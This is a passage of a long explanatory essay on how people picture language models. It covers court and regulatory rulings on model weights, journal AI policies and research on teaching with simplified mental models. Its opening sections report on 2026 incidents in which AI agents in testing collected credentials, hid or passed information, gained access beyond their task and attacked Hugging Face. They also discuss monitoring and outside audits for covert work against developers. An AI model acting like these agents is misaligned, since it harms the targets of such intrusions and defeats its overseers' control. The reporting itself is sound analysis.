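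On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot. A reader offered a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to finish its task and that communicating or hiding information became useful for that. The two views are compatible. The reader was describing instrumental convergence, an idea in Field's survey, and researchers who use it to argue that AI could be extremely dangerous don't assume that the system feels malice.

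Even the desire to pass the test may be too simple an explanation. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect credentials and gain access that might be useful to the group. This evidence isn't enough to call the behaviour loyalty, or to assume that a model's behaviour always serves the goal it was given.

### Low expectations and high concern

People can have a low opinion of language models' abilities and still think the models are dangerous. The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a paper about the dangers of language models, and Bender has continued to warn about them. Lisikh, who expects little of models, tells readers never to treat them as trustworthy sources. These critics worry that people will rely on bad output, and that danger is greater when a model is less capable than it seems.

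Rejecting the next-word account doesn't settle how risky AI is either. Piper writes that someone who rejects it may still think AI will never develop a will that could conflict with humanity's, or may think it is time to call their congressman. One of her readers complained about people who act as if disproving the parrot argument proves that superintelligence is five to ten years away.

Some prominent sceptics of extreme risk base their argument on how slowly organisations adopt new technology, rather than on a simple picture of the network. In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, accept that AI could transform society as electricity did. But they distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of building products and the even slower work of getting organisations to change how they operate. Factories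 needed decades to reorganise around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar delay with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give institutions time to notice problems and respond.

They also argue that safety can't be a property of the model alone. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so much of the defence has to come from elsewhere, such as spam filters and banks' checks on payments. None of this depends on whether a network reasons or merely imitates reasoning. To refute them, a critic would have to show that institutional adoption of AI is faster than they expect, or that AI can do great harm without being widely adopted.

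The events of 2026 bear on that second possibility. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mainly on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so slow adoption did not protect outsiders from them. But the events in India support the emphasis on ordinary defences, because basic security would have closed many of the routes the agents used. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, had it been running on these tests.

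### What a count of incidents leaves out

The number of known incidents kept rising through the autumn. OpenAI disclosed six more in September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The company rated two of the next batch "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

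California sued OpenAI on 16 November. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's allegation that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* adds that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. The article also notes that the larger figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, and that no court has tested the allegations.

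These totals can't be converted into incident rates because the companies have not published the number of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong. The totals also depend on how hard people look and what they choose to report. A company that monitors its agents closely may appear more dangerous than one that doesn't, and the Indian organisations would have counted no incidents.

The British figure of 10 in 122, or about 8%, is a rate for one set of tests, and it would be wrong to apply it to office assistants or customer-service agents. ExploitGym likewise instructs agents to break into software, rewards them for success and includes tasks that can't be done. Agents with everyday jobs have different instructions and incentives. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction comes from the same narrow test, so it doesn't show how ChatGPT would behave in every other situation.

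METR's investigation didn't cover whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced it. OpenAI had locked away the main model, so the investigators couldn't run new tests on it. They also had too many records to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. They found no sign that these agents had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

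Answering the open questions requires experiments on the models and access to their training records. According to The Decoder, METR argued in July that investigators should ask whether an agent would go further under different conditions and whether particular training runs had reinforced its behaviour. In November, OpenAI agreed to give four outside groups access to internal models and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Apollo Research, will study whether the models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

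## Simplified accounts in law, regulation and institutional rules

Courts and regulators often have to apply old rules to language models, and the result can depend on how they think the model works. In a copyright case, a judge may have to decide whether a file of weights is a copy of a song. A regulator may have to decide whether the weights contain personal information, because data protection law gives people rights over information about them. Few of these officials examine a network themselves. They rely on experts, on what the parties tell them, and on comparisons with things the law already covers.

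Matthijs Maas, who studies AI law, collected 55 such comparisons in a 2023 review. He argued that analogies influence which problems reach the political agenda and how legislators and judges respond, and he warned against adopting one without reflection. But an analogy can appear in a ruling without affecting it. A reader can test this by checking whether the ruling's other reasons support the result on their own.

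### Whether the weights contain personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If a model's weights contain such information, even storing the weights on a server falls under the regulation, and people could ask a company to correct or delete the information about them. Developers would struggle to comply, because they can't edit weights line by line.

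In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) concluded in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* that language models store no personal data. Its argument starts from tokens. In its example, a typical tokenizer cuts the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") into "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and a full stop. According to the authority, a model learns only how such fragments go together. It learns, for instance, that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does, which would make *Mühe* ("effort"). That is a pattern in the language, not information about Mia Müller. The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they point to a particular person or object, and the authority argued that word fragments don't.

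The description of tokens is accurate, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. No single character in a letter about Mia Müller refers to her either, because the information is in the order of the characters. A model can also hold the order of tokens, as Llama 3.1 70B did with a Harry Potter novel. The authority is right that nobody can reconstruct all of the training data from a model, but that doesn't settle whether the weights hold a particular person's medical history.

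The authority also based an argument on the effort needed to extract training data. Under EU law, a means of identifying a person counts only if it is lawful and doesn't take disproportionate time, money or labour. Researchers who extract training data need expertise, and they need the original data to confirm a match. In one well-known attack the queries cost only $200, but the authority pointed out that this figure leaves out the researchers' time and the nine terabytes of text they searched. The argument may be a good one for most private individuals, whose details appear in few documents. It can't support a general claim about all models, because the effort depends on the model, the person and the methods available.

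Other regulators disagreed with Hamburg's finding, which Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) called controversial. In October 2024 the authority in Baden-Württemberg, another German state, said that someone may be identifiable from numbers that encode data, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. Denmark's authority, however, had taken Hamburg's view before Hamburg did, comparing a model to a statistical report that contains only totals.

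The Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep national regulators consistent, to settle the matter. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the Board wrote that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, represented by mathematical objects. It added that information can relate to a person even if its encoding hides the connection. This weakens the argument from fragments.

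The Board considers a model anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data from it directly or get such data by querying it, deliberately or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and the company must supply the evidence. Some models can never qualify as anonymous, such as one trained on recordings of a person to imitate their voice.

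| | HmbBfDI | EDPB |
|---|---|---|
| What training leaves in the weights | Abstract patterns between word fragments | Possibly information about individuals |
| Keeping a model on a server | Outside the GDPR | Inside it, unless the model is anonymous |
| Using a model that another company trained unlawfully | The developer's violation doesn't affect the user | The user should have checked how the developer trained it, unless it is anonymous |
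| Training on personal data, and personal data in replies | Inside the GDPR | Inside the GDPR |

The two bodies apply the same law to the same technology, but their different descriptions of the weights lead to different duties. Suppose a hospital buys a model and later learns that the developer had no right to use some of the training data. On Hamburg's view, the hospital can keep using the model as long as it handles questions and answers lawfully. On the Board's view, a regulator could ask what the hospital did to check for this problem before it started using the model.

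The Board's test fits the evidence better because it requires the risk to be insignificant for *any* person in the training data, and memorisation is very uneven. But this requirement also makes anonymity hard to prove, because a failed attempt at extraction shows only that one method didn't work, and researchers keep finding new ones.

Germany's federal commissioner (BfDI) took up the Board's premise in 2025. Its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* invited comments until the end of August, and gave memorisation as the reason models may contain personal data. The commissioner based this claim about risk on how models work, and in this case researchers can test it.

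### Nine song lyrics in Munich

On 11 November 2025 a Munich court ruled that two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, contained unlawful copies of nine German song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, had brought the case. The songs included Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". According to LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained the models on all nine. (LG München I is the German name for Munich Regional Court I.)

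GEMA argued in court that a chatbot works like a database for texts it has memorised, because the probability of each token in such a text is often close to 100%. OpenAI replied that its models store no particular training data and reflect only the patterns they learned from the training set as a whole. It also argued that probabilities between tokens don't exist in the model until someone enters a prompt.

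GEMA's claim is close to the stored-answers account, though limited to memorised text. OpenAI's is a version of the next-word account, which a company accused of copying has an interest in promoting. Both claims describe something real, since a prompt starts the calculation that produces the probabilities, but the weights that make one continuation almost certain were there before anyone typed the prompt.

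GEMA's lawyers had turned web search off and asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were. It returned recognisable lyrics with some errors. OpenAI said that the lawyers had provoked this output. To show how a user could do so, OpenAI gave the chatbot thirteen small puzzles, such as finding another word for "without breath" and multiplying six by six, and asked it to join the answers. The result combined lines from "Atemlos" and "36 Grad", two of the disputed songs.

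The judges thought this example helped GEMA, because the puzzles put the lyrics into the prompt piece by piece, whereas GEMA's questions supplied only a song's title, so the rest must have come from the model. They also ruled out chance because the lyrics were long and complex. Researchers use the same reasoning when they test models for memorised books, and it doesn't require a theory of what happens inside the model.

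German courts treat a work as copied if it is fixed in a physical form that lets people perceive it, directly or with technical help. EU law likewise covers copies in any form. LG München I therefore found it sufficient that the information in the weights enabled the models to generate the lyrics recognisably. The judges expressly left open how memorisation works. They thought it made no difference whether it was called storing or, in OpenAI's terms, reflecting what a model has learned.

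In the ruling, the judges compared the model's weights to two familiar types of file. The first was the MP3, which EU law regards as a copy of a recording even though it discards much of the original. This comparison helps to decide the case because it answers the objection that the weights hold the lyrics only in an altered and incomplete form. The second was a type of JPEG in which the information about a picture is scattered through the file. The result would stand without this comparison, because the judges had a separate legal reason for not requiring GEMA to point to the part of the model that contained a song.

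The finding matters in practice because the court prohibited copies in the model separately from copies in its replies. A filter could keep lyrics out of the replies, but it wouldn't change the weights. OpenAI told the court that researchers can't yet make a model unlearn a particular text. GEMA suggested training a new model on data without the duplicates, or paying for licences.

OpenAI also relied on an exception in German law for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns. The judges accepted that the exception applies to training in principle, and excluded only the copies that remain in the model afterwards. A developer whose model learns from a song without memorising it could still rely on the exception. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) describes a slightly broader exclusion, in which the exception covered the preparation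 of training data but not the training itself.

Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the court stretched the meaning of reproduction by applying it to something incidental to training. But the judges distinguished learning from copying, and GEMA had shown that the models could produce these particular lyrics. The objection is stronger against another passage, in which the judges wrote that a copy can exist even if retrieving it takes special knowledge and full access to the parameters. They didn't need this point to decide the case, and it could make a developer liable for text that no ordinary user would see.

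The judges held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the lyrics in the replies because the prompts were so simple. They added that responsibility can shift to a user who provokes an infringing reply. The law firm CMS notes that the court dismissed GEMA's claims about personality rights, which concerned the chatbot's garbled versions of the songs. The published judgment lists an appeal at Munich's Higher Regional Court, with no date for a decision.

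### Stable Diffusion in London

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that the image-generating model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The judges had different evidence and different questions before them, though commentators could easily read the two rulings as a disagreement about what a neural network is.

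Getty had dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that any had taken place in the United Kingdom. It had also dropped its claim about the images the model produced, after Stability blocked the relevant prompts. This left a claim under British rules designed for imported goods, which make it unlawful to import or deal in an "article" that one knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because Stability had copied Getty's photographs while making it. Getty didn't argue that the weights contained the photographs.

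The judge accepted that an article can be intangible, so a file of weights could qualify. But she held that a model which has never stored or reproduced the works is not a copy of them, and so cannot be an infringing copy.

| | *GEMA v. OpenAI* | *Getty Images v. Stability AI* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which generate text | Stable Diffusion, which generates images |
| Claim about the weights | They contain nine lyrics | Stability copied photographs to make them |
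| Legal question | Has someone fixed the work in a form that can make it perceptible? | Is the model an article that is an infringing copy? |
| Finding | The models contain copies | The model is not a copy |

Both findings could be correct, since GPT-4o may hold the words of a famous song while Stable Diffusion holds none of the photographs Getty relied on. The London judge described the weights as the product of patterns learned in training, which resembles OpenAI's argument in Munich. But the parties in London weren't disputing whether the weights held the photographs, so she didn't have to choose between competing accounts of what the weights contain.

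German and English law may still differ. The Munich judges treated the ability to regenerate a work as proof that the model contained it. An English court with the same evidence would have to decide whether a model "stores" a text that it can reliably reproduce, which the Getty case didn't test. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

An American ruling suggests that it may not always matter whether a model contains copies of its training data. In June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup assumed, as the authors claimed, that Anthropic's models had kept compressed copies of their books, the same picture that helped GEMA to win in Munich. He still held that the training was fair use, partly because he considered the use highly transformative and the authors hadn't alleged that infringing copies reached users. He refused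 to excuse the pirated books that Anthropic had kept in its own library.

Alsup did rely on a different comparison, one that belongs to the person account. He likened the authors' fear of competition from books written with AI to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing works. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court rejected the analogy, because a schoolchild can't help one person produce countless books with very little effort.

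Alsup used the analogy to dismiss the threat to the authors' market without asking how many sales they might lose. It may not have changed the outcome, because he had other grounds for finding fair use. Chhabria also ruled for the developer, Meta, because the authors in his case had presented too little evidence of harm to their market. His objection to the analogy matters more for later cases, in which authors may bring better evidence.

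In a July ruling against Suno, a music generator, Munich Regional Court I again prohibited the use of songs without permission (LG München I, 2026). The order covers five songs and the refrain of a sixth, and part of it forbids copying them in the United States to train a model. That part applies to the copies a developer makes before and during training, whether or not the finished weights contain the songs. A court can therefore restrict training without adopting an account of what a model is.

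### A refund and six invented cases

Two of the best-known cases about chatbots required even less knowledge of how they work. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could apply for one within 90 days of buying his ticket. Another page on the airline's website ruled out refunds for completed trips, and Air Canada refused to pay.

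In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$650 in damages. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the submission remarkable. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that a company is responsible for all the information on its website.

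Rivers therefore rejected the person account as a way of assigning blame, but he didn't replace it with a theory of language models. Air Canada hadn't told him what sort of chatbot it used. Moffatt used the chatbot a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so it may have followed a script. The ruling applies whether the chatbot followed a script or ran on a language model, so it is a more durable precedent than one that depends on a description of the technology.

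A mistaken mental model caused the trouble in *Mata v. Avianca*, though it didn't decide how the case ended. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT for legal research, and his side filed a brief citing six court decisions that didn't exist. He later told the judge that he had thought of ChatGPT as a kind of super search engine and hadn't imagined that it could make up cases. He had even asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real, and the reply was yes. People who hold the stored-answers account would find that reply reassuring, because a database can only return cases it contains.

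In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000 because the lawyers hadn't checked the citations and had stood by them after the other side and the court questioned whether the cases existed. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool for assistance. A lawyer who understood language models perfectly would have deserved the same penalty for the same conduct.

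Other courts responded by requiring lawyers to disclose their use of AI or to certify that they had checked its output. Lin observes that some of these orders regulate "AI use" in general rather than addressing the specific danger of invented sources. Under a broad order, a lawyer has to declare that a chatbot corrected her punctuation, but doesn't have to declare anything if she copies an invented case from someone else's brief. A requirement to look up every cited case would apply in both situations and wouldn't depend on how people think the software works.

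### Rules for authors

Scientific publishers have also written assumptions about language models into their rules. Lin examined the policies of the publisher SAGE, the Association for Psychological Science (APS) and the American Psychological Association (APA) as they stood in April 2026. He agrees with much of what these organisations ask authors to do, such as disclosing AI use, checking citations and protecting confidential material, but objects to some of the reasons they give.

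SAGE warns that models "could inadvertently reproduce significant text chunks from existing sources without due citation". Models do sometimes reproduce text, but Lin worries that the warning encourages readers to picture a model as a lookup table. An author with that picture might run a chatbot's draft through plagiarism-detection software, find no copied passages, and conclude that nothing needs a citation. The draft could still have borrowed another researcher's argument in different words, which Lin thinks is the more common problem.

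SAGE and APS also state that these systems are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Readers may infer from this that a model has such abilities either completely or not at all. An editor who accepts the statement might assume that a chatbot can't find a flaw in a statistical analysis, although a journal could test this. An editor who sees a chatbot find one such flaw might make the opposite mistake, deciding that the whole statement is false and trusting the chatbot with an entire review. Lin recommends asking how reliably a particular system performs a particular task.

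His criticism of the APA is less convincing. The APA tells authors that the organisation running a generative AI will "likely" have access to whatever they enter. Lin replies, correctly, that this treats different products as if they all handled data the same way. A model on an author's own computer needn't send anything to anyone, and some commercial services promise not to keep or reuse what customers type. But the APA said only that access was likely, and an author who doesn't know where a service stores its data is wise to assume the company can read it.

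Most of this language could be deleted without changing what the rules require. If SAGE removed its remark about creative thinking, authors would still have to disclose their use of AI and answer for what they publish. The rules themselves may also have little effect. Lin cites an analysis which found that about 70% of journals had adopted AI policies, and that journals with policies didn't differ detectably from the rest in how much AI-assisted writing they published. The wording could still influence its readers. A reviewer who reads in a publisher's policy that models can't think critically may apply that belief to decisions the policy doesn't cover.

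### A government text that separates the model from the product

In 2024 the American standards agency NIST published the *Generative AI Profile*, voluntary guidance for organisations on managing risk. It takes more account of how these systems are built. Lin praises it for distinguishing between a pretrained model, an adapted version, and the system people finally use. The profile recommends that organisations record further training and any use of retrieved documents, and keep monitoring a system after release.

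These distinctions help locate a fault. If a hospital's chatbot gives out-of-date advice about a drug, the cause might be old training text, a later round of training on poor examples, or a document collection that nobody has updated. Replacing a document is quick, while retraining a model is slow and can have side effects. A rule that refers only to "the AI" does not help the hospital decide which to do, or whether the developer or its own staff should do it.

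The *Profile* uses the next-word account without drawing the usual conclusion that the mechanism limits what a system can do. NIST attributes invented facts to next-token prediction, but adds that such prediction can produce accurate statements as well as false ones. It treats the mechanism as a reason to check a system's output.

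## How teachers and researchers judge a simplification

A teacher with ten minutes and a class of twelve-year-olds has to leave out far more than NIST did for its readers, who manage risk for a living. Leaving things out isn't a fault in itself, since a complete description of a language model would have to list billions of weights, and nobody would learn anything from it. But some omissions mislead people, and philosophers, psychologists and teachers have proposed different ways to identify which ones do.

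One standard is that whatever a simplified explanation keeps must be true. The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig defended a similar standard in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), arguing that people understand a subject only if their central beliefs about it are true, though they may be wrong about minor details. On this view, a teacher can explain only that a language model gives every possible next token a probability, but she can't say that a chatbot looks up its answers, because that gets a central point wrong.

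A more practical standard is whether learners can use the explanation to predict what they need to. This standard fits Norman's view that a mental model need not be correct, as long as it works.

Teachers also have to think about later lessons. The psychologist Jerome Bruner argued in *The Process of Education* (1960) that schools could teach any subject to a child of any age in some intellectually honest form, and return to it in more depth as the child grew. This works only if the later lessons can add to the early one. If pupils have to unlearn the early explanation, it may have done more harm than good.

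### A control panel for a starship

Kieras and Bovair (1983) pointed out in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* that people use telephones without any idea of how the telephone network works. They suspected that knowing how a device works helps only when people can use that knowledge to figure out what to do.

To test this, they gave 40 people a small panel of switches, buttons and lights, and the task of making one light flash. Everyone had the same training in ten procedures, two for normal use and eight for malfunctions. Half learned the procedures by rote. The other half were first taught that the panel fired the "phaser bank" of the starship *Enterprise*. In this account, power flowed from a main switch through an energy booster into two accumulators, and a knob connected one of these to the phasers. Lights showed whether the booster and the main accumulator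 were working.

| | Learned the model first | Learned by rote |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct responses over three tests | 80% | 67% |
| Shortcuts taken where possible, a week later | 48% | 16% |

The model helped people find shortcuts. If the booster's light stayed off, no energy could reach either accumulator, so anyone who knew the layout could skip the remaining steps and report a fault. People who had learned the procedure by rote mostly carried out those steps anyway.

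In a second experiment, ten people had to discover the procedures for themselves. On the first round of malfunctions, those who knew the model tried an average of 9.2 actions per fault, and the others tried 23.1. By the last round, the others had found the same procedures by trial and error, and the difference had disappeared.

The model also had drawbacks. People took 1,141 seconds to learn it and saved about 760 seconds over the ten procedures, so anyone who needed only those ten would have finished sooner without it. People who knew the model also more often made the mistake of deciding that the device was dead without pressing the button to check. They did this about 49 times, compared with about 15 times in the rote group. And when the fault lay in the phasers themselves, 80% of the model group pointlessly tried the other accumulator, although they could have inferred from the lights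 and the diagram together that it wouldn't help.

Kieras's follow-up, *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, found that people gained little from knowing the device's overall function or the principles behind it. They needed information that let them infer the exact steps. If the same holds for chatbots, someone checking a bibliography will gain less from a lesson on attention mechanisms than from knowing that a model can cite a book that doesn't exist. But the comparison may be limited, because a panel with ten correct procedures is much simpler than a chatbot.

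### Falsehoods that help

The panel had a laboratory computer behind it, not phasers. The explanation was fictional, but it worked because its imaginary parts affected one another in the same way as the parts of the simulation. Kvanvig's standard seems to rule out this explanation, but the philosopher Catherine Elgin would accept it.

In *True Enough* (2017), Elgin argues that science is full of "felicitous falsehoods", inaccurate representations that still serve their purpose. Physicists explain the behaviour of gases by imagining molecules that have no size and don't attract one another. No such gas exists, but the equations fit ordinary air closely and show how pressure depends on temperature and volume. Elgin has also used the example of a schoolchild who believes that humans descended from apes. If the child is picturing modern apes, the belief is false, because humans and chimpanzees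 both descend from an extinct species. The child is still closer to understanding evolution than one who thinks that humans have no animal ancestors.

Philosophers such as Michael Strevens object that experts learn something true from an idealisation. When a model leaves out the size of molecules, experts understand that molecular size makes almost no difference here. If so, the physicist's understanding consists of truths after all, and she knows which parts of the picture to ignore, unlike a pupil who hears that a chatbot "looks things up".

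Elgin could reply that the child who is taught that humans descended from apes doesn't know either, and has still learned something. That seems right, but a child can go years without needing the exact ancestry of humans, while the lookup story can mislead her the first time a chatbot invents a source for her homework. A teacher can reasonably use a falsehood if pupils won't rely on the false part, or if she tells them where it stops working.

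### Analogies that outstay their welcome

In *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts* (1989), Rand Spiro and colleagues warned that later teaching may not correct an early simplification. They had found misconceptions among medical students that seemed to come from analogies in early lessons. One analogy compares the tiny levers that contract a muscle to the oars of a rowing crew. It shows that many small pulls add up to a large one, but it wrongly suggests that the levers pull in unison, as rowers do. Spiro and colleagues recommended using several analogies for one subject, each chosen to correct what the others get wrong.

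An experiment on electricity shows why one analogy is rarely enough. In *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds* (1983), a chapter in the same volume as Norman's, Dedre Gentner and Donald Gentner compared two ways people think of current, as water in pipes and as a crowd passing through gates. Two resistors side by side let through more current than one. People who imagine narrow pipes tend to think of the resistors as two obstacles and expect less flow, while people who imagine gates can see that two gates let more of the crowd through.

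When the researchers taught novices one analogy or the other, those taught the crowd analogy did better on such resistors. The water analogy should have helped with combinations of batteries, which behave like tanks of water at different heights, but it didn't help as expected. Many people had mistaken ideas about water tanks. Learners can take from an analogy only what they already know about its familiar half. For the same reason, comparing a chatbot to autocomplete won't help a pupil who thinks her phone looks up the next word in a list.

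The three videos used by Chen and colleagues are a rough equivalent for language models, but the researchers measured attitudes and reliance. In an experiment like the Gentners', researchers would teach one group that a chatbot is a blurry photograph of the web and another that it is an actor playing a part, then compare the mistakes each group made in predicting what the chatbot would do.

### Six misconceptions, with a question for each

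Lin instead sorts errors by what they confuse, using four distinctions. The first is between the task a model was trained on and the system people use. The second is between the range of replies a model could give and the one it gives, as when a refund agent that usually looks up the order happens to refuse. The third is between information in the weights, in the context and in outside storage. The fourth is between doing a task well and being an agent with beliefs and intentions. Each of the six misconceptions he lists contains something true but blurs at least one of these distinctions.

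| Misconception | The true part | What it blurs | A question that exposes the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models are just autocomplete | Pretraining rewards next-token prediction | Training task and deployed system | What changes when the model has tools? |
| Models are the average of the internet | Pretraining fits the patterns common in its text | Range of replies and single reply | What changes with a new prompt or temperature? |
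| Models only memorise | They do reproduce some texts | Weights, context and outside storage | Does this output actually match a source? |
| A chatbot remembers everything about me, or nothing | The weights stay fixed in use, but products may store chats | Weights, context and outside storage | Where does this product keep the information? |
| Safety training is a removable filter | Some products do have separate filters | Training and outside filters | What changes if only the fine-tuning changes? |
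| Models think like people, or understand nothing | They do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Competence and agency | Which tasks can it do reliably? |

(For the filter, Lin's own list gives as the true part that fine-tuning changes the weights, which is really the correction. The entry here comes from his discussion.)

The "average of the internet" is the one misconception that none of the four common accounts covers. Lin argues that a model learns rare continuations as well as common ones, and that bland replies mostly come from product choices such as a low temperature and cautious standing instructions. He mentions Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images with the image model DALL·E for an exhibition and kept about 20. Lin also cites research in which stories written with a model's help seemed more creative individually but were more alike as a group. So people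 who complain of sameness have noticed a real pattern in ordinary use, even if they are wrong to think it inevitable. A class could test this in a few minutes by asking a model for the same story under different instructions.

Lin's best evidence for looking at the whole system comes from medicine. In a 2024 trial, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. In a later trial with the same cases, the doctor and the AI each made an assessment, and the AI then combined the two. Doctors' accuracy was 82 to 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. Knowing how good the model was would not have been enough to predict either result.

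The scheme is one author's proposal, and the paper offers no data to support it. Lin doesn't test whether his questions change anyone's mind, or whether two people using the scheme would classify the same statement the same way. His answer to the last misconception is also open to dispute. He states that current systems lack human-like understanding, and where he first says so, he cites only an earlier paper of his own. In the conclusion he is more cautious and leaves open whether models "genuinely understand".

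Specialists disagree on this. In a 2022 survey of 480 researchers in language processing by Julian Michael and colleagues, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing, understand language in some non-trivial sense. "Human-like" understanding is a stronger claim, so some of that 51% may agree with Lin. Still, a teacher who used his scheme as an answer key would be treating an open question as settled.

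### Correcting what changes a decision

Lin's list doesn't rank the errors by the harm they do. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed a method that comes close to doing so, which they describe in *Risk Communication: A Mental Models Approach* (2002).

The researchers first ask specialists to help map a hazard, with arrows showing what affects what. They then interview ordinary people, starting with an open request such as "tell me about radon". Unlike Searchlight's list, this request doesn't suggest an answer. The researchers compare the interviews with the map and send a questionnaire to a larger group to find out how common each belief is. Finally, they write a message that addresses the gaps and errors most likely to affect what people do, and test it on readers.

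Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer, illustrates this. Half of any quantity of radon decays in about four days, so the problem fades once a builder stops more from getting in. A leaflet about radon can leave out most of nuclear physics, but it needs to include this fact. Some people believed that the gas contaminated a house for good, and someone who believes this has little reason to test for radon, since nothing could be done about a bad result.

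The stored-answers account of chatbots is a strong candidate for correction because it affects whether people check a source. The lawyer Steven Schwartz thought he was using a search engine, so he had no reason to look for invented cases. Someone about to paste a medical letter into a chatbot needs to know where the company keeps what users type, but details such as how a tokenizer merges pairs of letters are necessary for hardly anyone. Researchers could also use interviews to find out what people think checking involves, which Zhou's participants rarely explained.

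The method works less well for neural networks than it did for radon. Specialists agree about radioactive decay but not about whether a model understands, so their map would have to leave that part blank. The map would also go out of date, because radon behaves as it did in 2002, but a chatbot that couldn't search the web last year may be able to now.

### What pupils believe and what tests reward

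In *Finnish 5th and 6th graders' misconceptions about artificial intelligence* (2024), Pekka Mertala and Janne Fagerlund analysed answers from 195 pupils, collected before ChatGPT was released. They found three misconceptions. Some pupils described AI as something that didn't involve technology, and some as human-like. Others thought AI was a machine whose makers had installed its knowledge or intelligence in advance, which combines the stored-answers and program accounts. Most pupils said they knew little about AI, so the researchers judged that these ideas probably weren't deeply held, in which case a good first lesson would have little to correct.

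In a 2023 study, Pavlo Antonenko and Brian Abramowitz found that science teachers have misconceptions too. Official advice may not always help them. Lin cites an analysis that found UNESCO's guidance on generative AI in education described models in terms normally used for people.

Tests show which answer educators consider right. In the Searchlight poll, it was "guessing what words should come next". *How do people think AI works?*, by an education scholar, counts the other 72% of respondents as wrong and treats knowing that AI "generates rather than retrieves" as a basic requirement.

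The next-word answer was the best option on the list, but no option was accurate for someone who knew that her chatbot searches the web and then writes a reply from the results. The answer also leaves out training on rewards and how the model arrives at its guess. A person can get full marks and still conclude that a chatbot can't solve a new problem.

Other tests come closer to measuring use. Yueqiao Jin and colleagues developed the 20-question, multiple-choice Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test (GLAT) and tried it on 355 university students. Scores predicted students' performance on tasks with a chatbot better than their ratings of their own skill did. This is evidence that the test measures something useful, though general ability could explain part of the link. The result also doesn't show which explanation of how chatbots work, if any, helped the students who did better.

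### The framework for schools

The OECD and the European Commission launched the final version of their AI literacy framework for schools on 18 June 2026. Rowe (2026), in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, reports that more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries had commented. The final version sets out what pupils should know at three levels, and puts more weight on reflection and on healthy limits to the use of AI. No school system has to adopt it, but it will inform PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, which will assess media and AI literacy for the first time in 2029.

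According to the OECD and European Union's framework, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), beginners should know that AI is a non-human tool whose output rests on "patterns of data" and that it "lacks authentic context or understanding". This, rather than "it predicts the next word", is the framework's basic lesson about how AI works. Beginners practise by picking out misleading phrases such as "AI thinks", which is close to what Bender and Inie want. Older pupils explain how particular tools work without using human terms, "focussing on programmed processes rather than human qualities".

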